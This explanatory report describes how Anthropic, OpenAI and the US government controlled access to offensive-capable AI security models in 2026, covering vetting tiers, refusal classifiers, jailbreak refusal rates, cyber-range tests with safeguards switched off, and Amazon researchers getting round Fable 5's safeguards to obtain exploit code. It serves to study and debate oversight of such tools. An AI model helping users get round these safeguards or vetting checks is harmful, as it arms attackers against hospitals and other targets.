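# Who Should License Access to Offensive-Capable AI

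## What restricted access to offensive-capable AI means

Offensive-capable AI is AI that can do substantial parts of a computer attack, such as finding a flaw in a program and writing code to exploit it. Several models reached that point in 2026. Their developers, chiefly the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, limit the security work the models will do for the general public and lift some of those limits for people and organisations they have checked. Since mid-2026, the US government has also influenced who gets this access. The arrangement works much like licensing, but no licensing statute sets the criteria or gives rejected applicants a right of appeal.

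### One request, two possible senders

Suppose a software maker has announced a flaw in its file server and published a fix. Someone then asks an AI model to write a working exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw to break in. The request may come from a hospital security engineer who cannot take the server offline before the weekend and needs to know whether the temporary protections hold. It may also come from an extortion gang looking for hospitals that have not yet installed the fix. Both can send the same request and receive the same code.

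Work of this kind is dual use. It serves both defence and attack, because the most convincing proof that a flaw matters is a program that exploits it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives a plainer example: a programmer might ask a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code" before repairing it, and an intruder might ask the same before breaking in. Asking for an explanation does little to tell them apart, since the intruder can type the same one as the programmer. An AI developer that wants to serve the programmer and refuse the intruder therefore has to learn something about the person asking.

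A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets an outsider do something the owner never meant to allow. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that uses a vulnerability, and a zero-day exploit uses one for which the software's maker has no fix yet. In a penetration test, testers attack a system at its owner's request and report how they got in. A red team imitates a chosen adversary, often over weeks, to test an organisation's people and alarms as well as its software. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the software's maker privately and withholds the details from the public until a fix is ready.

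OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes a case of coordinated disclosure. CERT Polska, a Polish computer emergency team, used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in the operating system of MikroTik routers, tested the findings on real systems, and told MikroTik, which released fixes. CERT Polska then confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed. Attackers were therefore targeting the same equipment that the researchers were studying. To understand what they had found, the researchers had to do some of what an attacker does, and they differed from attackers in their permission and purpose, which can't be seen in code.

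### Refusals, and how vetting lifts them

Cyber safeguards block security requests that a developer judges dangerous. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests and adds automated filters, separate programs called classifiers that look for signs of suspicious activity. OpenAI used both on GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and warned that developers and security professionals might run into them while it adjusted the settings. The strictness of the safeguards can also depend on the account. For GPT-6 Astra, a September 2026 model, OpenAI refuses a broader range of requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk.

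These barriers sometimes fail. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into answering what it would normally refuse, so roughly one in twelve still got through. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. These results are a poor guide to how often ordinary users get forbidden answers, but a determined attacker would use prompts like these.

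Developers offer to unblock only some requests. Cycode, a software-security vendor that joined Anthropic's programme, distinguishes two classes of blocked request. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, have little or no defensive value, and Anthropic keeps them blocked. High-risk dual-use work, such as exploiting a vulnerability, has clear defensive uses, and Anthropic will unblock it for some customers.

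Those customers have to pass vetting, a check of the applicant's identity, purpose, record and security. Whoever makes the decision is the gatekeeper, and a successful applicant receives an access tier, a level of permission that determines which security tasks the user may request. A request for a working exploit can span two tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* places vulnerability validation in its lowest tier, which individuals may join, and exploit development in a higher tier for organisations only. The hospital engineer's request involves both, because she needs to build an exploit to validate a vulnerability. OpenAI similarly listed exploit development among the uses of GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier model that it paired with stronger verification. Under its current programme, Daybreak, OpenAI reduces refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra only in a tier called Daybreak Red, for which individuals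 cannot ordinarily apply. The same model may therefore give code to one engineer and refuse another who makes the same request.

### What a grant of access shares with a licence

A licence is permission from an authority to do something otherwise barred. Drivers, surgeons and explosives dealers hold licences, and a company's grant of access has much in common with them. Anthropic sets criteria for access, and a testing firm can support its application with, for example, a recent public credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic also sets conditions on the user's own security and on whose systems the user may work on. It normally retains data from the user's sessions to watch for misuse, and it may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies.

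Anthropic's system of access may lack the law that surrounds a licence. No licensing statute fixes Anthropic's criteria, so the company can rewrite them, as it did in October 2026 when it replaced a single level of access with three. It promises applicants a decision by email but does not promise to explain a refusal. A rejected applicant may apply again after seven days, but the same company decides the new request, whereas in an appeal someone other than the original decision-maker reviews the decision and can change it.

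A company's refusal also restricts less than the lack of a driving licence does. An unlicensed driver may not take any car onto a public road, but a researcher whom Anthropic rejects is barred only from Anthropic's models. The researcher may still apply to OpenAI, write the exploit by hand, or use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. While good substitutes exist, the company can fairly be described as a seller choosing its customers. That description becomes less fair if a handful of firms hold by far the strongest tools and apply similar tests, because a refusal from all of them would begin to work like the loss of a permit to practise.

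Government involvement does not by itself supply the missing law. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the US government's framework as a de facto licensing system and noted in mid-October that the administration had not released it to the public. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, similarly objects that the executive can impose heavy sanctions on an AI company without being bound by a specific statute or having to publish its reasoning. A public gatekeeper, like a private one, can operate with little accountability, which is the duty to explain decisions to someone who can judge them and impose consequences.

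The omission would matter less if gatekeepers rarely made mistakes. They can wrongly refuse someone who would have used the access legitimately, or wrongly admit someone who will misuse it. Anthropic wrote in one version of its help page that it expects to decline some eligible applications incorrectly.

### Release, capability and admission

In public debate about restricted AI, people often conflate three decisions: whether a developer may release a model, which of the model's capabilities the developer restricts, and which users the developer gives access to them.

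Anthropic made a decision about release in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the general public. The US government made another when it issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two later Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Decisions about capability are narrower. For example, they might let any customer ask a model to review code for mistakes but block exploit development. Decisions about admission determine whether a particular person or organisation, such as a student, a hospital or a two-person testing firm, gets past that block.

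In *Claude Mythos*, Crespo compared Anthropic's restraint with the controls on nuclear systems and aviation, where safety has to come before deployment at scale. The comparison works well for deciding whether to release a model but poorly for deciding who should have access to it. Aviation authorities certify aircraft and license pilots separately, and an aircraft's certificate doesn't determine who should fly it.

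Still, each decision affects how much the others matter. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic explained that general release of Mythos-level capabilities needed stronger safeguards than it, or to its knowledge any other developer, had built. Anthropic could not block dangerous requests without also blocking safe ones, so it withheld the whole model from the public, and organisations got either full access or none. Roughly 50 partners had access at first, and in June the company began to add about 150 organisations. Once a developer can sell a model publicly with some tasks blocked, it can offer tiers of access, and the number of people who must apply depends on how much it blocks. That number could be very large, since Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced security capabilities.

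Two companies can also assess similar risks and give access to very different numbers of users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's short list of partners with OpenAI's attempt to make its tools widely available to verified defenders.

The US executive order of June 2026 addresses both the release of models and the admission of users. It applies to "covered frontier models", which the government finds to exceed a classified threshold of cyber capability, and to "trusted partners", the organisations chosen for early access to them. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The question of who should license access concerns this choice of users. A person might want the state to control releases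 strictly but leave admission to the developers, or the reverse.

### What the models can do

The case for restricting access depends on what the models can do, and the most useful public measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI tracks the length of the security tasks a model can reliably finish, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, though AISI could not yet say whether the faster pace would last.

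AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a later test on a range with better defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI gave each model access to the network without login credentials and told it to gain administrative control of the fictional company's research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours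 and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. During the runs, the models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools.

AISI switched off the models' safeguards for the test, so the result is closer to what a gatekeeper controls than to what an ordinary customer can get. It does not show that the models can break into any well-run organisation, because no human defenders were watching, AISI had disabled one important Windows protection for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models more internal access at the start than the testers intended. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and the models might well do better with more computing budget or a human guide. AISI's description is reasonable as a claim about the models' skill, but weaker as a claim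 about how the network would have held up if its router had worked as designed.

In a different test, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the outside evaluator Irregular worked with OpenAI to try Astra on 226 challenges on real systems. Astra solved 86, a large gain over GPT-5.6 Sol's 34, but left 140 unsolved. An existing benchmark, ExploitBench, covers the task the hospital engineer requested. It supplies a vulnerability and measures whether a model can develop an exploit that works from end to end. British and American government testers used it to score models in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

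Any restriction on the leading models will also be effective for only a limited time. AISI found in July that recent open-weight models performed about as well on security tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. Meanwhile, attacks are rising. The centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Better detection could explain part of the increase.

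### Main events of 2026

- 5 February: OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber.
- 7 April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview, for selected partners only.
- 14 April: OpenAI adds access tiers and a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber.
- 2 June: Anthropic announces access for about 150 more organisations.
- June: A US executive order provides for trusted partners and covered frontier models.
- July: OpenAI models under test break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
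- 18 July: Constantin reports that the White House is choosing which companies get new models.
- August: OpenAI says it cannot rule out that Astra reaches "Critical", the top cyber threshold in its safety framework.
- 6 October: Anthropic divides its verification programme into three tiers.
- 1 December: AISI publishes the Zero Energy results.

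## How company access programmes admit, refuse and remove users

Anthropic and OpenAI both rewrote their access rules several times in 2026. Anthropic began by choosing a few dozen organisations to use a model that it would not sell to the public, while OpenAI started by checking the identity of people who wanted fewer refusals from a model already in general use. By early December, both companies ran tiered programmes. Individuals could ordinarily reach only the lowest tier, and organisations could reach higher tiers by proving more about themselves.

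### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its chosen group Project Glasswing. The first partners, roughly 50 in April, included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, CyberScoop reported. They used Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code for vulnerabilities. In June, Anthropic began adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. These included industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare, and many were vendors whose code other organisations depend on. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it received the model.

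Anthropic justified its selection by the damage that a successful attack on these organisations would do. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This test makes sense for a company rationing a tool it considers too dangerous to sell, because a couple of hundred users will protect far more people if they maintain operating systems and payment networks than if they maintain hobby projects. But the test measures how badly an organisation needs defending, which has little to do with whether it is trustworthy. It also leaves out almost everyone. A regional hospital, for example, would struggle to meet it however careful its staff were.

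Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The figure comes from Anthropic's survey of a limited number of partners, and the company expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Even the lower number suggests that admission was very valuable. But Anthropic had written in June that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. Axios argued in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that access to models had joined talent, data and infrastructure as a source of commercial advantage in the security industry.

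### The first Cyber Verification Program

Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran the Cyber Verification Program, which was free and took applications. It covered Opus and Sonnet, two model families that Anthropic sells to the public. An approval email of 2 September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), indicates what a successful applicant received. Anthropic lifted its default blocks on basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work, but only for the uses the applicant had described and only on one account. It still blocked prohibited uses, including command-and-control infrastructure, the servers an intruder uses to direct hacked machines.

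Anthropic explained why it was widening access in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026). It argued that the riskiest behaviour happens when a user has direct access to a model and can try to steer it towards harm. A user who receives only a particular output, such as a patch or an alert, has much less room to do so. Anthropic therefore put Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer never prompts the model. This deals well with steering but less well with misuse of the output, because a detailed report of an unfixed flaw in widely used code would help an intruder as much as the code's maintainer.

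### Anthropic's three tiers

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing and the older programme into a new Cyber Verification Program with three tiers, which it announced in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Every tier includes the company's strongest models. The tiers differ in what Anthropic lets those models do, how much an applicant must prove, and how tightly the applicant must control its own staff and devices. The table sets out the rules Anthropic had published by early December.

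| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, building attack detection, sorting and validating vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development, building offensive tools | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure and research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only: testing firms, in-house red teams, government red teams | Organisations only, with authority to test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers |
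| Seat limit | No default limit; an individual's access covers that person alone | 75 users | 25 users |
| Evidence | Identity or business verification and a description of the work | The same, plus proof of an established testing practice | Proof of authority to test such systems, and details of work that Red Team Access blocks |
| Security controls | Multi-factor authentication; API keys replaced every seven days. Stricter rules from 15 December 2026 | Phishing-resistant authentication, seven-day keys, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks | All the Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
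| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews were running late | None |

Multi-factor authentication requires something more than a password to sign in, and the phishing-resistant kind protects the account even when a fake website has fooled the user. An API key is a secret code that identifies a customer's program to Anthropic's service. Anthropic asks Red Team applicants to attest that they replace these keys every seven days, but its set-up instructions contradict this by telling them to turn keys off. An applicant would be safer turning them off, which is the stricter instruction.

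Specialized Access has the fewest restrictions, and Anthropic reviews every application for it in collaboration with the US government. Applicants must specialise in authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, and must explain why the tier below is insufficient. Running such a system is not enough to qualify. Existing Glasswing members, which Anthropic picked in April and June for their importance, moved into Specialized Access without a new review for the models they already used.

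At every access level, Anthropic bars mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), extortion, election interference and any request that states a malicious purpose. Help Net Security reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) that Red Team users are still blocked in real time from actions such as deploying ransomware.

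The same article reports a test of how much each tier unlocks. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each of the ten challenges in CyScenarioBench, which require a model to plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. With the public's safeguards on, Anthropic's filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, or 68%. *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a rate of 67.6% for the same model without safeguards, so on this benchmark, passing the Red Team review had about the same effect as removing the safeguards.

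The challenges in the Defense Access test consist of the kind of operation that the tier is meant to prevent, so the 46 blocks are mostly a sign that it works as designed. They don't measure how often Anthropic's filters will interrupt a defender's ordinary malware analysis. The four successes are more troubling for security, because Anthropic aims to approve people for this tier in two days, and some of those people could occasionally take a model through a whole simulated attack.

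### An application from start to finish

The hospital engineer who wants a working exploit before the weekend may need her hospital to hold Red Team Access. An in-house team qualifies by documenting the hospital's security programme, naming its lead, confirming that someone with authority over the systems approves each test, and providing evidence of either certified testers or past work. Because the hospital is critical infrastructure, it may also have to provide its listing in a sector registry. A hospital without a red team would hire a testing firm, and Anthropic then wants the firm to apply.

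A security testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's access programme with one independent proof in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Without one, a firm with four testers has to supply four things: a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, proof that two of its testers hold offensive security certificates, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check itself in a public registry or certification directory, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually won't be enough.

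An administrator of the firm's Claude account applies through an online portal, giving the firm's legal name, address and registration number. The administrator also shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The firm also attests to its security controls. Anthropic can enforce a few of these itself by keeping any part of the account with the wrong key settings inactive until someone corrects them. For others, such as background checks on staff, the published procedure requires only the firm's attestation. After submission, the firm can download a copy of the application but cannot edit or cancel it.

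Anthropic replies by email with a decision or a request for more information. If the firm already qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that tier while the Red Team review continues. This is useful because a slow decision about exploit development doesn't hold up the less sensitive work.

After a firm is approved for Red Team Access, its administrator must assign the programme to a workspace, a separate area of the account, and add testers whom the firm named in its application before anyone can use it. In Claude Console, the account type for developers, every administrator takes up a seat, even one who never uses the model. If a firm exceeds 75 seats, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

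The firm still can't work for the hospital. Its approval covers only internal use, meaning security work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. Anthropic also counts independent bug bounty research as internal. Work for a client needs another application, usually for what Anthropic calls a managed service, in which the firm's staff operate the model and the client receives finished deliverables, such as a report, but not the model's raw output. A company officer has to approve the arrangement, and Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. Starting client work without this approval breaks the programme's terms and risks removal. A testing firm that had already passed both reviews could start at once, but one that applied only after the hospital approached it would be approved too late to help that weekend, even if Anthropic met all its targets.

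Anthropic accepts applications from software firms for products that use Defense Access only if customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept products in which customers write their own prompts, because a vetted company would then be passing the capability to people Anthropic has not checked.

### Monitoring, refusal and removal at Anthropic

Anthropic by default retains data from everyone admitted to its programme, for 30 days in the case of Mythos models. Automated systems flag suspicious use and people review the flags. A testing firm's data may include the unpatched weaknesses of a client's network, so retaining it creates a security risk. Organisations that already had an exemption for Anthropic's strongest models can keep it. The company also plans to introduce Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would let eligible customers store the data in cloud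 infrastructure they control while automated monitoring continued.

Approved users can still be blocked by mistake. Anthropic's September approval email asked them to check that they were using the right account and that the task was not prohibited, then report the block through a dedicated form. Anthropic promised to review each reported block. This is a more concrete remedy than the company offers applicants it does not admit.

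A rejected applicant keeps access to the public models and any lower tier that Anthropic granted. Anthropic tells applicants "You also can reapply after seven days", and recommends doing so if something has changed or the applicant has stronger evidence. This helps a firm that forgot to attach a certificate, but it is less helpful to an organisation refused because of the wider considerations that Anthropic listed in October. These included an organisation's legal environment, the risk that someone could divert the capability or compel the organisation to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. An applicant refused because of its country's laws can't change them in a week, and may not know that they were the reason for the refusal.

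Anthropic can "narrow, or withdraw program access at any time in our sole discretion" only if it sees activity that violates its policies, but it also decides whether a violation has occurred. The wording has also changed. In the September email, the company reserved the right to act when a user's activity fell outside the approved uses. In October, its help page allowed it to review, narrow or withdraw a grant without specifying what would justify doing so. Including the clause quoted above, there were three versions of the conditions for losing access between September and December.

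### OpenAI's route from Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February as a pilot based on identity and trust. It argued that blocking ambiguous requests had long hindered people acting in good faith. It also argued that many capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available anyway, and it wanted defenders to have its best tools before then. Researchers who needed even more permissive models could express interest in an invitation-only programme.

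Two days after it added tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, OpenAI published *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), which named supporting organisations such as Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare. Large banks and security vendors are prominent in the list, much as they are in Glasswing's. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so that they could test its capabilities and safeguards. It awarded some smaller organisations credits from a $10 million fund. Recipients included Trail of Bits, which researches vulnerabilities, and Semgrep, which works on software supply-chain security.

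OpenAI launched its Daybreak programme in May and added the Blue and Red tiers on 10 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). The Stack described Blue as offering flagship models with some security controls off, and Red as permitting offensive work. Blue covers defensive work such as malware analysis and checking patches. Red adds penetration testing, red teaming and exploit development. Under the rules OpenAI had published by the end of November, the tier also determines which models have relaxed safeguards, and the selection for Blue users is rather poor.

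| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with one exception | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
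| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

The exception is for a Blue user who works inside an organisation that holds Red approval. A solo researcher with Blue has the same safeguards on OpenAI's newest models as someone who never applied, although OpenAI says it is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue users. OpenAI restricts individuals by model as well as by task. At Anthropic, the same researcher could use Mythos 5.2, the company's most capable model for security work, but only for the tasks that Defense Access allows.

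Companies, governments and individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue. A few individuals may hold Red as an exception, but individuals have no form for requesting it. Access to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires a further approval in addition to Red, and its users must connect from approved internet addresses.

OpenAI evaluates identity, risk and intended use, as well as an applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion somewhat resembles Glasswing's approach, since OpenAI could treat two equally honest applicants differently because one protects more people. A commercial contract does not guarantee approval.

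*Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes OpenAI's intake and eligibility review for companies. A company administrator has to submit the application. As with Anthropic, someone still has to turn on access after approval. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, users of the newer models also have to switch on Daybreak before making a request, because it is off by default.

OpenAI is less clear than Anthropic about work for clients. It lets users test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorisation, as penetration testers do. But it also restricts Daybreak to internal use and bars customer-facing workflows, and refers companies that want them to a partner programme. A testing firm whose staff use the model and whose client sees only a report probably stays within the rules, but it would be wise to ask OpenAI first.

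### Identity checks and the hardware key

OpenAI requires individual applicants to secure their accounts before it checks their identity. An applicant needs a paid plan and must enrol in Advanced Account Security, a setting that replaces passwords and emailed codes with stronger sign-in methods. At least one of those methods must be a compatible hardware key, a small physical device holding a secret that nobody can copy off it. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. Passing the identity check does not guarantee approval.

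These requirements guard against the theft of a vetted person's account, which would give the thief access without vetting. But an owner who loses every sign-in method and all the recovery keys may lose the account permanently, because OpenAI's support staff cannot reset it.

In August, OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 September to add a hardware key. It later moved the deadline to 1 October, and users had to comply by then to keep their access. Organisations follow their own onboarding rules, but a person who holds Blue as an individual must still add a key, even if they belong to a small business's shared workspace.

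### What OpenAI tells people it refuses or removes

When an identity check fails, OpenAI tells the applicant to follow the on-screen instructions. The applicant may try again if the system offers another attempt. If the account remains ineligible, OpenAI says support staff cannot override the decision, grant access or give details of the checks behind it, so a refused user may learn only the result. Daybreak is not available in some regions, and applicants there cannot get approval whatever their record.

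These rules are a little less strict than the ones they replaced. In August, OpenAI told applicants that verification "does not support retries or appeals". By mid-November it had removed that sentence, but it still said that support could not change a verification result. A second attempt helps an applicant whose photograph was blurred, but it helps less when the system has misjudged someone, because the same system assesses them again.

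An individual who disables Advanced Account Security, or no longer has a qualifying key, can lose approval. The revocation notice specifies which requirement changed, so the user gets a better explanation than after a failed identity check. A user who restores the setting must still verify their identity again and go through another review, with no guarantee of regaining access.

OpenAI has also removed users because of its own mistake. In August it reported that it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and withdrawn access from the individual Blue accounts affected. It accepted responsibility and apologised, but the users had to reapply under the current eligibility rules, and OpenAI did not promise to restore their access. Making them reapply was prudent if the fault had let in people who had never passed a proper check, but it was harder on anyone who had met every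 requirement the first time.

Even after approving a user, OpenAI may block or slow a request that looks risky, or pass it to a different model, and the model itself may decline to help. A user who thinks a clearly defensive request was blocked by mistake can send support the error message and a short, redacted description of the task. Daybreak approval does not exempt a customer from data retention or cancel an exemption the customer already has, but a customer with an exemption must set up a separate safety-processing system before using GPT-6 Cyber.

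### Access to biology models

Anthropic similarly restricts biology work, out of concern that a model might help someone make a weapon. Its Fable models share their underlying model with the Mythos line but have safeguards that block or limit risky work. Anthropic said that Fable would continue to block professional biology and drug-development queries, and that biologists and chemists would have to use its Opus-class models in the meantime. *Made with Fable 5.1* announced an access programme, developed with the US government, to let vetted scientists use the advanced biology capabilities of Mythos 5.1. Life scientists can now apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval for security work, such as a penetration tester's Red Team Access, does not lift the biology safeguards.

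## How the US government came to influence who gets access in 2026

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves who could use their most capable security models. By the end of that month, the US Commerce Secretary, acting under export-control law, had sent Anthropic a list of organisations that could use Mythos 5 without an export licence, and OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies at the government's request. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that provided for early access by selected organisations, but officials intervened before they had finished designing that system.

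### The executive order of 2 June

Less than two weeks before he signed the order, Trump declined to sign a draft of it because he was concerned it would stifle innovation, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The firm found only one substantive difference. The draft gave the government up to 90 days of early access to new models, and the signed order gave it up to 30.

In the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified method of measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage, decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Since the tests are classified, outsiders cannot check whether the director treats similar models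 alike.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer could ask the government whether a model still in development exceeds the threshold. If it does, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners, and could work with officials to select those partners. Fortune (2026) instead summarised the 30 days as a period before broader release. The order does not specify how long the partners would have the model before the public, so a developer that followed every step could wait much longer than 30 days before selling it publicly.

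Trump said the partners' early access was meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. He did not specify who is eligible, how to apply, or who decides if a developer and the government disagree about a candidate. Davis Wright Tremaine listed the selection of partners among the unanswered questions. In the order, Trump also called for guidance to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The hospital whose engineer wants a working exploit may be the kind of organisation he had in mind. But the order creates no enforceable right, so the hospital could not use it to demand access.

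Under one clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The White House highlighted this clause in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, and added that the administration was not in the business of "picking winners and losers". The clause covers the development, publication, release and distribution of models, but it does not expressly mention decisions about who may use them, although the same section invites officials to help choose those users. It also limits only the powers that the section itself might confer, so departments could still require licences where another law allowed it, and the Commerce Department did so ten days later.

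Trump also gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle. It is meant to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities so that participants don't interfere with each other, confirm what they find, and prioritize the distribution of patches. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. Davis Wright Tremaine compared the plan to Project Glasswing, which has similar aims. The clearinghouse could ease the shortage Anthropic had described in capacity to verify and patch flaws. But the order does not promise participants a model, which Glasswing members received.

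### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small number of Glasswing partners. The government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release. The claim that it also approved the launch rests on one unnamed person close to Anthropic, who spoke to Reuters for *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), published in Dawn.

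At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

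Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the legal basis. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had sent an "is-informed letter", which notifies a particular company that it needs a licence for specified exports. He required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or transferring it to a foreign person, and he treated remote access as a transfer.

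Lutnick cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's export regulations also allow it to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Reuters, which saw the letter, reported that Lutnick identified this risk and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply.

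Mayer Brown, a law firm, considered this use of export law unprecedented. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked that power. The firm accepted that the models' reported offensive abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, while Lutnick's licence requirement covered every foreign person. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) similarly described a shift from controlling transfers of sensitive technology to controlling the use of a model. An Anthropic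 customer with employees in Canada soon sued to overturn the directive.

### What prompted it

Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the national security concern. It later traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the researchers had got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration.

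Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. But it had reviewed the report with Amazon and the government, and either could have contradicted its account. If the results are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not already get from less capable models.

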